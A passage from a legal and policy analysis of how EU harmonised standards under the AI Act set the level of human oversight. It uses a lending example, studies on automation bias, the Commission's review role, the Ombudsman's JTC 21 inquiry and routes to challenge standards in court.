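| Wrong refusals caught | 20 of 80 (25%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Wrong refusals sent out | 60 | 20 |
| Share of refusals sent out that are wrong | 60 of 980 (6.1%) | 20 of 940 (2.1%) |

The larger team catches 40 more wrong refusals a day and needs 16 more people. That comes to 128 extra hours a day, or 3.2 hours for each extra wrong refusal caught. At €30 an hour, catching each one costs €96. Over 250 working days, the lender would pay €960,000 for 10,000 fewer wrong refusals.

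Suppose the lender makes €50 on an average loan to someone it should have accepted. The 40 extra corrections earn it €2,000 a day and cost €3,840, so a lender that counts only its own profit will keep five reviewers. Now suppose a wrong refusal also costs the applicant €100, because another lender charges more. The 40 corrections are worth €6,000 a day to the lender and the applicants together, so 21 reviewers are the better choice. The two calculations use the same evidence but give different answers because only the second includes the applicants' losses.

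Measurement can still help find a way of reviewing that catches more errors. With ten minutes per case, five reviewers can handle 240 refusals a day. If they pick them at random, they will see about 19 wrong ones and catch about 14, fewer than the 20 they catch by rushing through all 1,000. But suppose the 240 refusals about which the software is least certain include 48 of the 80 errors. If the reviewers check those instead and still catch 75% of the errors, they will correct 36 a day with no extra staff, 16 more than by rushing.

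It also leaves 32 people with no chance of correction, because the software made the wrong decision about them with high confidence. If many of them had unusual credit histories because they had recently moved to the country, the most efficient system would also raise a question of discrimination.

Several parties could decide whether 40 fewer wrong refusals justify 16 more staff. The lender pays the reviewers and, in this example, bears only a third of the loss from each mistake. The software provider has to identify suitable measures before it sells the system, but a product that requires 21 reviewers is harder to sell than one that requires five. CEN and CENELEC could write a minimum into the standard. The provider would repeat it in the instructions for use, which Article 26 obliges the lender to follow, so the lender would have to meet a private committee's minimum even though it never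 chose to apply the standard. Parliament and the Council could set the level themselves, as they did for biometric matches. Only the applicants have no part in the decision unless a public body makes it.

### What experiments can settle

The example assumes that more time raises the share of errors caught from 25% to 75%. If it rose only to 35%, the 16 extra reviewers would catch eight more errors a day at a cost of €480 each, and far fewer people would defend hiring them. Whether more time, training or information helps reviewers catch more errors is an empirical question, and experiments have shown that reviewers often miss many errors.

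In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and even the very experienced only 46%. The study was small, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

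It also matters when reviewers see the AI's answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgement. This supports a design rule that reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's answer. The rule takes more of their time, and it does not help a reviewer whose only task is to approve or reject a refusal already on the screen.

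The results for discrimination are less encouraging. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions, both of which the Act treats as high-risk. The participants were as likely to follow the advice of a discriminatory system as that of a fair one. A lender would therefore have little reason to expect its staff to notice unfair refusals, even if it hired more of them.

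Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combinations did better when the humans alone outperformed the AI. A human check can therefore lower overall accuracy if the reviewers perform worse than the system. Oversight can still be useful, since Article 14 aims to reduce harm to people rather than to maximise average accuracy, but these results undermine the assumption that adding a person always adds protection.

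These experiments differ in their tasks and in how often the machine was wrong, so a standard for lending could not copy a catch rate from any of them. A provider would have to run its own test. It could plant 100 refusals known to be wrong among real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 25, the true catch rate is probably between about 17% and 34%, which is precise enough to distinguish the lender's two staffing levels. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts empirical tests like this one with checklists drawn from Article 14. Checklists are simple, but they may not show whether oversight reduces risk, and they could include endless items, from the reviewer's skills to the maximum length of a shift.

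An experiment can show that reviewers catch 25% of wrong refusals and would catch 75% if given ten minutes, but someone must still set the pass mark by deciding which rate is "commensurate" with the risk.

### The case for treating the level as technical

The European Commission describes harmonised standards as translating legal requirements into technical specifications, and names human oversight among the subjects. On this view, the legislature already made the political choice when it decided that people must be able to oversee high-risk AI, stated the aim, named the relevant factors and required a two-person check where it considered the danger greatest. The remaining work is to apply those instructions to particular products, which engineers do routinely, for example when they decide how quickly a machine must stop after someone presses the emergency button.

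There is also a practical argument against fixing the level in a law. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) argues that a general standard can require oversight capabilities but cannot set thresholds that make sense in every sector. A miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a medical diagnosis tool. Parliament would face the same difficulty, and it amends laws slowly.

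The argument is strong for capabilities and test methods, but weaker for the level of strictness. Bisconti and Galisai say that the tolerance for error depends partly on "societal expectations", which a technical committee has no special ability to assess. They propose separate standards for each sector, containing the thresholds that the general standard leaves out. This would solve the engineering problem, but the same private bodies would then set the thresholds one sector at a time.

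### The case for treating it as political

EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, takes the opposite view in general terms. Its paper *The role of standards and standardisation processes* objects to using harmonised standards for decisions that need a democratic process, and criticises the standards bodies as dominated by industry. The objection depends on showing that the choice is not purely technical, because industry dominance would matter less if it were.

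The lending example supplies that evidence. Two people could accept every figure in it and still disagree about the staffing, because one gives more weight to the applicant's loss. Some refusals, such as a refusal of social benefits, also affect rights more directly than refusing a loan does. In *Parliament v Council*, the Court reserved the powers of border guards at sea to the legislature because they involved conflicting interests and serious interference with rights. A lender's staffing interferes with rights far less than boarding a ship does, but a system that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits comes closer.

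Article 14(5) strengthens this case. Parliament and the Council left it to Union or national law, not to experts, to decide whether a second reviewer was disproportionate at the border. It would be odd if a private committee could settle whether even one person must look at a benefits case before a decision is made. The legislature may have singled out biometric identification because it cared less about fixing the level elsewhere, but that would be a reason to give providers flexibility, not to let CEN and CENELEC set a uniform level that the Commission then endorses.

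The word "effectively" in paragraph 1 narrows the dispute somewhat. A court could find that a review which catches almost no errors is not effective oversight, even if a standard permits it. That would set a legal minimum, but it would not help much in choosing between a team that catches half the errors and one that catches three-quarters.

How strict human oversight must be is better treated as a political question than a technical one. Evidence can rule out bad options, such as a rushed review of every case when targeted review catches more errors, and it can estimate the costs and errors of the rest. But choosing among the remaining options still means deciding how to divide those costs and errors between deployers and the people they make decisions about, and the Act gives no rule for that.

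### A verdict for each clause

The four questions used to sort the choices in any standard have different answers for different parts of the oversight draft. The conclusions below depend on what each clause turns out to contain, because the same heading could cover either a test method or a limit.

| Clause in prEN 18229-3 | What evidence or the Act can settle | What would make it a political choice | Verdict |
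|---|---|---|---|
| Override, reversal and safe state (5.7) | Article 14 requires the functions, and tests show whether they work | Conditions that make an override hard to use | Technical |
| Testing for automation bias (5.5.2) | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch | A pass mark | Technical without a pass mark |
| Reaction timeframe (5.2.2) | How fast harm develops and how fast people respond | A time that knowingly allows some harm | Technical if the harm sets the time |
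| Overload (5.2.5) | The workload at which reviewers start to miss more | A minimum time or maximum caseload | Mixed |
| Categories of measure (5.3) | How many errors each category catches | Rules on who gets a review before a decision | Political |
| Infeasible real-time intervention (5.2.4) | Whether anyone could intervene in time | Permission to sell the system anyway | Political |
| Limitations on residual risk (5.4.2) | How much risk remains | How much of it people must accept | Political |
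| Biometric reviewers (5.8) | The Act sets two people and separate checks | The level of competence that counts as enough | Mostly technical |

Clause 5.2.4, on systems that act too quickly for a person to stop a harmful output, needs the closest reading. Article 14 requires providers to build in measures only "when technically feasible", but it still requires effective oversight. If the clause requires the provider to limit what such a system may do, it follows the Act. If it lets the provider replace intervention with a review the next day, the standards body is deciding that society will accept harm nobody can stop in time, which is a decision about whether the product belongs on the market.

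A small change in wording can turn the overload clause from a technical rule into a policy choice. A rule that the provider must measure how detection falls as the caseload rises, and report the results to the deployer, is technical. A cap of 50 cases a day per reviewer favours applicants over lenders, and a cap of 500 does the opposite. The measurements alone cannot determine either figure.

If the draft sets no levels and leaves the choice to providers, CEN and CENELEC have the same defence under *Meroni* as for the risk management draft, since Article 14(3) itself gives the provider the task of identifying measures. The presumption of conformity also causes the same difficulty, because the standard would protect whatever level the provider chose. A provider that selected five reviewers, recorded its reasons and followed the standard could claim that its oversight was "commensurate" with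 the risk, and an authority that preferred 21 would have to prove otherwise.

The drafters can avoid this by claiming that the standard covers less. The standardisation request requires Annex ZA to state which parts of a legal requirement a standard does not cover. The annex could list the five abilities in paragraph 4 and the two-person check in paragraph 5 as covered, and exclude whether the amount of oversight is commensurate with the risk. A provider's override button would then be presumed to work, but the provider would still have to justify to an authority how many people it expects to be available to use it.

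## What the Commission must check before approving a standard

Every argument that harmonised standards are lawful depends on the Commission's control. If a JTC 21 draft contains a choice about how many errors an AI system may make or how closely people must watch it, the Commission has to find that choice, judge it and accept it as its own. Signing off the finished text is not enough, because in *Meroni* the Court held that the High Authority had transferred its responsibility even though it could refuse to approve the scrap agencies' decisions.

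In January 2025 the Commission described its own role in almost the same way. Corporate Europe Observatory had asked whether a confidential process gave enough democratic control over rules that count as EU law. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) denied responsibility for the content that CEN and CENELEC produce "or the way in which they produce it", and said the Commission could only review drafted standards and decide whether to endorse them. It also said officials followed the AI work "much more than usual", so the Commission was already more involved in practice than its described legal role. A year later the Commission claimed a central role before, during and after the drafting.

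### The request

Before it issues a standardisation request, the Commission consults four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Officials call them Annex III organisations, after the annex to Regulation 1025/2012 that sets the criteria for them. Member states then vote on the request. The Commission writes the text itself only at the request stage, so political choices are easiest to deal with then.

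A request that did this would go through the vague words in the Act one by one. For "appropriate" accuracy, it could tell the drafters to define how to measure errors but not to set a limit on them. The Commission could set a level itself, with reasons, where it has the power to do so. If a choice belongs to Parliament and the Council, the request should tell the drafters to leave it out, because the Commission cannot make it either.

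The easiest sign of failure to spot is a clause in a finished draft that sets a number or a priority when neither the Act nor the request gives a criterion for it. The Commission can then check the clause only against its own opinion, formed after the fact. The AI request is weak here because it gives no criterion for how much human oversight is enough.

### Monitoring the drafting

While JTC 21 drafts, the Commission receives two sets of reports. Regulation 1025/2012 requires an annual report from each standards body, and the AI request also requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have helped small companies and civil society to take part. A report would be useful for the purposes of *Meroni* if it listed the disputed choices and how the working groups settled them. A report on deadlines and attendance can show that the project is late, but not that a committee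 has made a policy decision.

Seven Commission officials are also registered with JTC 21 as "European Counsellors", which lets them attend meetings but not vote. According to the European Commission, five work in the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. The other two, who are less active, deal with cybersecurity and with the coordination of digital standards. They attend plenaries, working groups and task groups, explain the law to the experts and try to spot problems that would later prevent citation, but they do not draft the standards.

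The lack of a vote is not a serious defect, because an official who had helped to write a clause would be a poor judge of it, and the Commission's power lies in deciding later whether to cite the standard. The written record is a bigger problem. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management, and for the experts' affiliations. The Commission replied in August that the department responsible did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. Yet five officials in the AI Office unit, and a few elsewhere, can log in to the CEN platform where JTC 21 keeps its files, and the January reply had said that the minutes of each meeting go on that platform.

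So officials can read the minutes, but the Commission apparently keeps no file of them. This may suit the Commission, because the EU's access rules cover only documents that an institution holds. But if someone challenged a clause in court in 2028, the Commission would have to show that it had noticed the choice and why it had accepted it, and an official's memory of the meeting is poor evidence.

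The February 2025 review of all the drafts is better documented. Officials found problems with the drafts' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The fit matters because a provider who follows one standard often has to apply parts of another, and a gap between the two can leave a legal requirement uncovered even if each text looks complete.

The cybersecurity draft is the clearest evidence that monitoring changes a text. In autumn 2025 JTC 21 gave it to the Commission for a preview before the public enquiry. The Commission listed the improvements it required before it could cite the standard, and the drafting team began what ETUC called a comprehensive redrafting, due to end before Christmas. The enquiry did not open until 7 May 2026. Drafts in progress are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission objected to technical gaps or to choices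 that JTC 21 should not have made.

At JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission representatives said they would assess every requested standard before its public enquiry, a check that used to come after drafting. According to CEN and CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, the remaining standards will be published only if the assessment is positive. In practice, the Commission can therefore stop a text well before deciding whether to cite it, although the standards bodies still decide how to rewrite it.

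### The October 2025 fast track

The October 2025 fast track makes the early assessment more important, because a draft that passes its enquiry can skip the formal vote, and CEN-CENELEC leaves the enquiry comments to the next version. JTC 21 is to start work on that version immediately after the current one is published.

If EN 18286 had passed its enquiry, for example, CEN and CENELEC could have published the text as it stood and left all 1,288 comments for later. Providers could meanwhile have relied on that version as soon as the Commission cited it.

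The public enquiry therefore no longer does much to check the first edition, unless enough national members vote against the draft. The Commission's assessment takes over that role, because the Commission becomes the only outsider that can get a clause changed before the standard takes effect. To do this properly, it would have to read the enquiry comments itself before citing the standard, and refuse or restrict the citation where a comment reveals a political choice. If it relied on its earlier assessment, it would approve the text without knowing what the public had said about it.

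Working groups reach consensus by arguing over each other's wording, which takes time but brings disagreements into the open. The small group that finishes the six most delayed drafts can settle the same points without leaving a record. The working groups then receive the drafts "for information and final comments", which gives them little room to reopen those points. The standards bodies answer that they consulted the Annex III organisations, that the working groups still see each draft, and that the measure is temporary.

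MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key people involved had voiced opposition to this. ETUC also recorded concerns among working-group experts, and the JTC 21 chair then prepared an implementation plan meant to take those concerns into account. The Commission backed the package in Copenhagen and blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

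The Commission understandably wants speed because it must make the Act workable by December 2027, but the deadline also weakens its control over the standards. Refusing a standard in the autumn of 2027 would leave providers without a presumption of conformity just as their obligations began, and everyone on JTC 21 knows it. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to write common specifications, though it would reconsider if a finished standard proved inadequate. Without a replacement ready, it will find it harder to reject a standard.

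### Assessment and citation

In its final assessment, the Commission must decide whether a standard meets the request and the parts of the Act it is meant to cover. For most EU product laws, the Commission can hire outside consultants to advise on this, but for AI it has kept the work in-house, with two AI Office units and the Joint Research Centre. That avoids a conflict of interest. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found that the consultancy EY, which had assessed standards in other fields, also had people on JTC 21. The Commission confirmed that EY would not assess the AI standards.

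The Commission says it will check whether each standard offers "a guaranteed level of protection" for the Act's essential requirements. This works well where the Act sets a level. For biometric matches, for example, assessors can check whether the standard requires two people to confirm each match separately. The Act sets no level for ordinary human oversight, so the assessors must either decide for themselves how much protection is enough or approve a standard that guarantees no particular level of protection.

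The checklist the officials use does not solve this. Its criteria concern clarity, reproducible tests and consistency with the law, and an oversight clause that caps reviewers at 500 cases a day could satisfy every one of them. The ban on interpreting legal requirements comes closest to addressing the problem. The Commission could add a short annex to each assessment with columns for the clause, the choice it contains, who made that choice (the Act, the request, JTC 21 or the provider), and why the Commission accepts it. For the risk management draft, the annex would list the provider as the one who decides what risk is acceptable, and the Commission would have to explain why a presumption of conformity should protect whatever the provider decides.

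Such an annex would also give the reasons that harmonised standards lack. If the Commission's decision says only that the standard meets the requirements, nobody can tell whether officials considered a disputed limit or overlooked it.

The Commission can approve part of a standard by citing it with restrictions. For example, it could approve the override functions in the oversight standard and withhold the presumption from a clause on caseloads. It still cannot write a different caseload into the text, whereas it can have a bank resolution scheme changed. The Commission says that once a standard fits the law, it may not interfere with the technical content. That rule is sound for a test method, but if officials applied it to a political choice that happened to fit the Act's loose wording, they would be leaving the choice to CEN and CENELEC.

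After citation, member states and the European Parliament can still lodge a formal objection.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The fullest outside examination of this control came from the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in case 1974/2025/MIK. Corporate Europe Observatory filed the complaint on 16 July 2025, after the exchange of January and a meeting with officials, while its request for minutes was still unanswered. Relying on *James Elliott* and *Public.Resource.Org*, it argued that standards which form part of EU law must follow the Union's rules on openness, and that the Commission must see to it. It asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise it on policy. The Commission should:

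- publish the affiliations of the experts who develop the standards
- make consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent
- publish the minutes and working documents of the committee and its working groups
- improve the balance of interests in standard-setting.

European Ombudsman Anjinho opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025. Her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, went further into the constitutional question than the complaint required. She noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to address "not only technical but also broader discretionary choices" about how high-risk systems should work. She also found it hard to reconcile the Commission's denial of responsibility with recent case law.

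The letter contained thirteen questions for the Commission. Five were about its review of the process and the results, including how it could reconcile its denial with the "detailed monitoring" that *James Elliott* describes, who would assess the standards and by what criteria, and what it would do about a deficient one. Three were about confidentiality and whether the public interest required disclosure of the committee's membership and work. The other five were about who sat on JTC 21, how the Annex III organisations took part and whether the Commission would accept the expert-group rules. Anjinho also asked to inspect documents, including the results of the interim reviews and a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations.

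She had asked for a reply by 15 January 2026, and the Commission sent it on 12 February. The Commission retreated somewhat on the main point. It said that the complainant had quoted the January 2025 statement incompletely, and it accepted responsibility for detailed monitoring and for checking the final drafts. It still maintained that the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content.

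The Commission rejected the expert-group rules for two reasons. Members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that build AI systems, and publishing the committee's work might damage the business model of CEN and CENELEC. The first is a good reason not to ban members with conflicts of interest, but they could still be required to disclose them. An engineer from Microsoft can say where she works and remain on the committee. The second might justify protecting the texts that the standards bodies sell, but publishing a membership list seems unlikely to reduce sales.

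The standards bodies' confidentiality rules are also less absolute than the complainant suggested. Their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal another person's identity or affiliation without that person's consent when they use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes. This would not prevent CEN and CENELEC from publishing a list themselves. A separate regulation does keep working documents internal.

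In a second letter, dated 30 April 2026, Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work and what it does to include different groups, but transparency remained unresolved. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open and how it would handle requests for documents about the drafting.

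The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, the standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before approval, and the Commission is working to involve more of civil society. She still stressed the importance of transparency for measures that will play a key role in carrying out EU law, and made a series of suggestions, all aimed at having the Commission use the means it has to encourage the standards bodies to open up their procedures. Two days later, the headline of the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) featured that request rather than the finding in the Commission's favour.

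The Commission could write publication duties into the next standardisation request, although CEN and CENELEC may refuse a request. It also funds both bodies and could attach conditions to the money. Under Regulation 1025/2012 it can ask for any draft, and their six-monthly reports must already account for who takes part. The proposed new standardisation law could require what is now only encouraged.

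The decision gives the Commission limited support. Unlike most critics, the Ombudsman's office had asked to see the interim reviews and had received what Anjinho called comprehensive documents, so its finding that the review has substance is good evidence. But maladministration is a different test from *Meroni*. An authority can supervise a private body diligently and still have given it too much to decide. When the decision came, the Commission had cited only one AI standard, on quality management, and none on accuracy, bias or human oversight.

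### Who sits in JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory told the Ombudsman that a few large technology companies dominate the committee. The Commission answered with a survey in which industry was in the minority. The committee has no public membership list, so both sides rely on figures from other sources.

| Claim | How it was obtained | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Of 143 members, 54 work for corporations, 24 for consultancies, 23 in academia or think tanks and 13 in civil society (Corporate Europe Observatory, January 2025) | Searches for "JTC21" on LinkedIn, plus posts by colleagues and conference profiles | Misses members who do not mention the committee online, and some memberships are unconfirmed |
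| Industry is the majority of more than 200 experts (Commission, January 2025) | A general statement. The list of members gives each expert's national standards body but not their employer | No official count |
| Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half (Commission, February 2026) | A questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness task group launched in March 2025 | Depends on who answered. The full results are on a password-protected platform |

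The figures conflict less than they seem to. Corporate Europe Observatory counts the 24 consultants as corporate, which gives 78 of 143, or 55%. If those consultants had ticked "independent" in the questionnaire, the corporate share would be 54 of 143, or 38%, and everyone else would make up well over half. The dispute may therefore be largely about whom the consultants work for, which the complainant wanted published. Multinational consultancies such as Deloitte and EY have several people on the committee, and participants do not have to name their clients.

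A head count also misses how much influence each person has. An officer in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. Another expert described people from seven countries who raised their hands to support similar opinions and all had the same line manager. Both spoke anonymously, and nobody outside the committee can check how common this is. But the rules make the second case possible, because a company with offices in several countries can join the standards body in each of them.

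These national bodies matter more than the working groups in votes. Where they publish their membership, industry usually has the most members. Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies made up more than half of the French AI committee and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch one. At the British body, BSI, two of 89 members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position.

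The company also hosted a JTC 21 plenary at its Dublin office in February 2024, together with the Irish standards body. The Commission saw no conflict of interest, noting that national bodies take turns hosting and that a university hosted the next meeting, in Bath.

The Annex III organisations do not vote. Their EU grants, which cover all their standards work and not only AI, average €1.65 million a year for small businesses, €1.37 million for consumers, €833,000 for environmental groups and €366,000 for trade unions. They also hold some influential posts. Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management, and ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group.

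At an event held by CEN and CENELEC (2026), ETUC called its formal right to deliver an opinion on a draft "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". It would need an expert in each of the 34 national bodies to influence the votes, and it does not have that.

A balanced committee would not make an unlawful delegation lawful. The Court in *Meroni* looked at how much discretion the agencies had, not at who ran them. A committee of philosophers would have no more right than one of software companies to decide how many honest claimants an authority may wrongly investigate. Membership still matters when the Commission checks a standard. If the Commission knows that most of the people who agreed a clause work for companies that will have to pay for human reviewers, it has reason to look harder at a low minimum. By its own account, it did not have that information in August 2025.

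### Public access to cited standards

The public can only judge the Commission's approval of a standard if it can read the standard. In 2018 two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org from the United States and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, saying that free copies would harm the commercial interests of CEN, whose national members sell the texts. The General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

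On 5 March 2024 the Grand Chamber overturned the General Court's judgment (C-588/21 P). The EU's rules on access to documents protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure, and the Court found one. It reasoned that cited standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the rule of law requires that people can freely find out what the law is and check whether a product meets it. The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect a cited standard. It also did not order the Commission to publish the texts in the Official Journal, so readers still have to request them.

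Anyone can therefore ask the Commission for the text of EN 18286, an AI standard it cited in October 2026. The ruling will cover each of the other standards in the Commission's request once the Commission cites it.

An earlier case, *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20, 2022), concerned unpublished standards. EU tobacco law sets maximum levels of tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide for cigarettes and requires measurement by ISO methods, which the Union had never published. Dutch anti-smoking campaigners argued that the testing machines gave readings that were too low, because smokers cover the tiny ventilation holes in the filter with their fingers and lips. The Grand Chamber upheld the reference to the unpublished methods, but held that such standards bind the public in general only if they appear in the Official Journal. Tobacco companies are bound anyway, because they can get the texts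 through the national standards bodies.

The two rulings are consistent if validity and access are treated as separate questions. A law may validly refer to an unpublished private standard, but the public has a right to a copy once the standard takes legal effect. *Stichting* may also matter for AI because a rejected loan applicant could argue that a lender cannot rely on a standard against her if the Official Journal never published its text. The argument is untested, and the Act, unlike the tobacco rules, makes following the standard optional.

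In December 2024 ISO and IEC, the international bodies for general and electrical standards, challenged the Commission's handling of *Public.Resource.Org* before the General Court (T-631/24), over the release of harmonised standards that reproduce their texts. It is unclear whether the court has ruled. The outcome matters because about 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international ones at the end of 2023. The action bears less directly on EN 18286, which JTC 21 wrote itself, but more than a third of the documents on the committee's autumn 2024 list closely resembled ISO and IEC texts.

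### Access to drafts

The Commission argues that *Public.Resource.Org* does not apply to draft standards. In its view, a standard has no legal effects and is not part of EU law until its reference appears in the Official Journal, because it creates no presumption of conformity before then. It says the same of minutes, agendas and experts' contributions. It concludes that the public interest the Court recognised does not apply to this material, and that it must refuse access because release would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

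The first step follows the Court's reasoning, which starts from the effects of citation. The second goes too far. The Court found one overriding public interest in a case about finished standards and, as the European Ombudsman observed, took no position on drafting documents. Another public interest could still justify disclosing those, such as knowing who shaped a rule on fundamental rights while it can still be changed. In *De Capitani* (T-540/15, 2018) the General Court required Parliament to justify withholding negotiating tables for a law still under discussion, so the fact that a text is not yet law does not by itself rule out disclosure. But that case concerned the Union's legislature, and the Commission insists that standardisation is a private activity.

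The commercial argument is also stronger for draft texts than for minutes or lists of affiliations. CEN's members sell the drafts, and a free copy may cost them a sale, but nobody buys the other documents. The Commission's better answer is that it does not hold most of these papers, but that makes its claim that it monitors in detail harder to prove.

It also points out that anyone can read and comment on a draft during the public enquiry. This is a reasonable substitute on the ordinary route, because the comments arrive before the text is final. On the fast track, the Commission may already have given its view of the text before the public could read it, and a clause may be cited unchanged despite objections raised during the enquiry.

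## Bringing a standard before the EU courts

The Ombudsman's findings do not bind the Commission, so anyone who wants a political choice in a cited AI standard struck down must go to court. An annulment action can be brought only against acts of the Union's institutions, bodies, offices and agencies. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, so the natural target is the Commission's decision to cite the standard. There are six routes, most of them in the TFEU.

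| Route | Who can use it | Target | Time limit | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annulment action (Article 263) | Member states, Parliament and the Council; others only with standing | A citation, a refusal to cite or a decision on a formal objection | Two months, plus short extensions | Companies and campaign groups struggle to show standing |
| Action for failure to act (Article 265) | As above | The Commission's silence on a finished standard | Ask the Commission to act, wait two months, then sue within two more | The case ends once the Commission takes a position |
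| Formal objection (Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012) | Member states and Parliament | The standard's fit with the law | None | The Commission itself decides the objection |
| Preliminary reference (Article 267) | A national judge, often at a party's suggestion | The standard's meaning, or the validity of its citation | None in EU law | The national case must turn on the standard |
| Plea of illegality (Article 277) | A party to a case already before the EU courts | A general act on which the contested act rests | None of its own | It cannot start a case |
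| Damages (Articles 268 and 340) | Anyone who has suffered a loss | The Commission's conduct | Five years | Serious breach and causation are hard to prove |

When the Commission publishes an act in the Official Journal, the General Court's rules start the two-month period for an annulment action 14 days after publication and add ten days at the end. If the Commission published its decision on EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, the day it took effect, the last day to sue is 7 January 2027.

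### Annulment actions and who may bring them

A dispute over a lawn mower produced the clearest statement that parties can challenge a citation. In 2013 Latvia's consumer authority obtained examples of a mower made by GGP Italy, and a Slovenian institute inspected one. The gap between the blade and the rear wall of its housing was 87 millimetres, but the 2010 version of the harmonised standard required at least 120. The company replied that it had built the mower to the 2006 version, which set no precise distance. Latvia acted against the mower, and in June 2015 the Commission declared the measure justified.

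In *GGP Italy v Commission* (2017), also known as the *Global Garden* case, the EU General Court annulled a Commission decision that had backed Latvia in a dispute over lawnmowers. The Commission had never expressly withdrawn its citation of the 2006 version of the mower standard, and a note in the Official Journal generally left the end date to the standards body, which had chosen 1 September 2013. Mowers built to the old version therefore kept their presumption of conformity until then. As a step in its reasoning, the court said that citation gives a standard its legal force and that parties can bring an annulment action against a decision to cite one, although the decision it annulled was not a citation.

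The company's standing was clear because the Commission's decision named it as the manufacturer, but the case was slow. The court refused to suspend the decision in December 2015, and the Commission found the Latvian ban unjustified only in 2018, five years after the inspection, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1892*.

Member states, Parliament and the Council can challenge the citation of a standard without showing that it affects them. Because a citation names no company, everyone else must pass one of two tests in Article 263. Under the older test, the act must be of "direct and individual concern" to the claimant. The Court of Justice interpreted individual concern narrowly in 1963, when Plaumann, a German clementine importer, sued over a customs duty. It held that the disputed decision affected Plaumann only as an importer, a trade anyone could take up. A cited AI standard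 likewise affects every provider in the same way, so Dingemann and Kottmann conclude that individual companies cannot sue.

Their conclusion leaves out the second test, which the Lisbon Treaty added. A company can challenge a "regulatory act", meaning an act of general application that is not legislation, if the act concerns it directly and entails no implementing measures. *European Judiciary and Harmonised Standards* (Cuccuru, 2018) builds on Schepel's argument that this test makes challenges by manufacturers possible. The Commission cites standards under its implementing powers, and the presumption of conformity follows from publication without any further decision.

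The claimant must still show direct concern, which requires an effect on its legal position. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged a Commission regulation on nitrogen oxide limits in road tests of new cars. They won in the General Court in 2018, but the Court of Justice overturned the judgment in January 2022 because the regulation did not directly concern them, according to Agence Europe's *Court rules inadmissible action of three European capitals against EU law*.

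An AI provider has a better case than the three cities, because the citation determines how it can prove compliance. But the Commission could answer that the Act allows other kinds of proof, so a company that dislikes the standard has suffered only a commercial disadvantage. No judgment settles this question for harmonised standards. Cuccuru adds that a company arguing that the citation restricts trade would have to show that the presumption of conformity caused the restriction, when the market might have adopted the standard anyway because it was good.

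Campaign groups have an even weaker case, since a citation gives them no rights or duties. The Annex III organisations have rights under Regulation 1025/2012, but mainly to consultation and information. Cuccuru doubts that they would go to court, partly because the Commission funds them. Drawing on an interview with an ETUC officer, Cuccuru also reports that litigation could harm relationships that depend on negotiation. Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint about JTC 21 to the Ombudsman, who does not require complainants to show that a decision affects them.

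The standards bodies may also want to sue if the Commission refuses to cite a standard because it contains a political choice. Dingemann and Kottmann doubt that they could. A refusal affects the manufacturers who would have relied on the citation, but it does not directly change the standards bodies' own rights or duties. A member state could bring the case instead. The Commission would have to give reasons for its refusal, or the courts would annul it.

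### Formal objections and the German cases

A member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection if it thinks a standard does not fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission must then decide whether to publish, keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. It consults a committee of member state representatives, which can block the decision if the standard is already cited but otherwise only advises.

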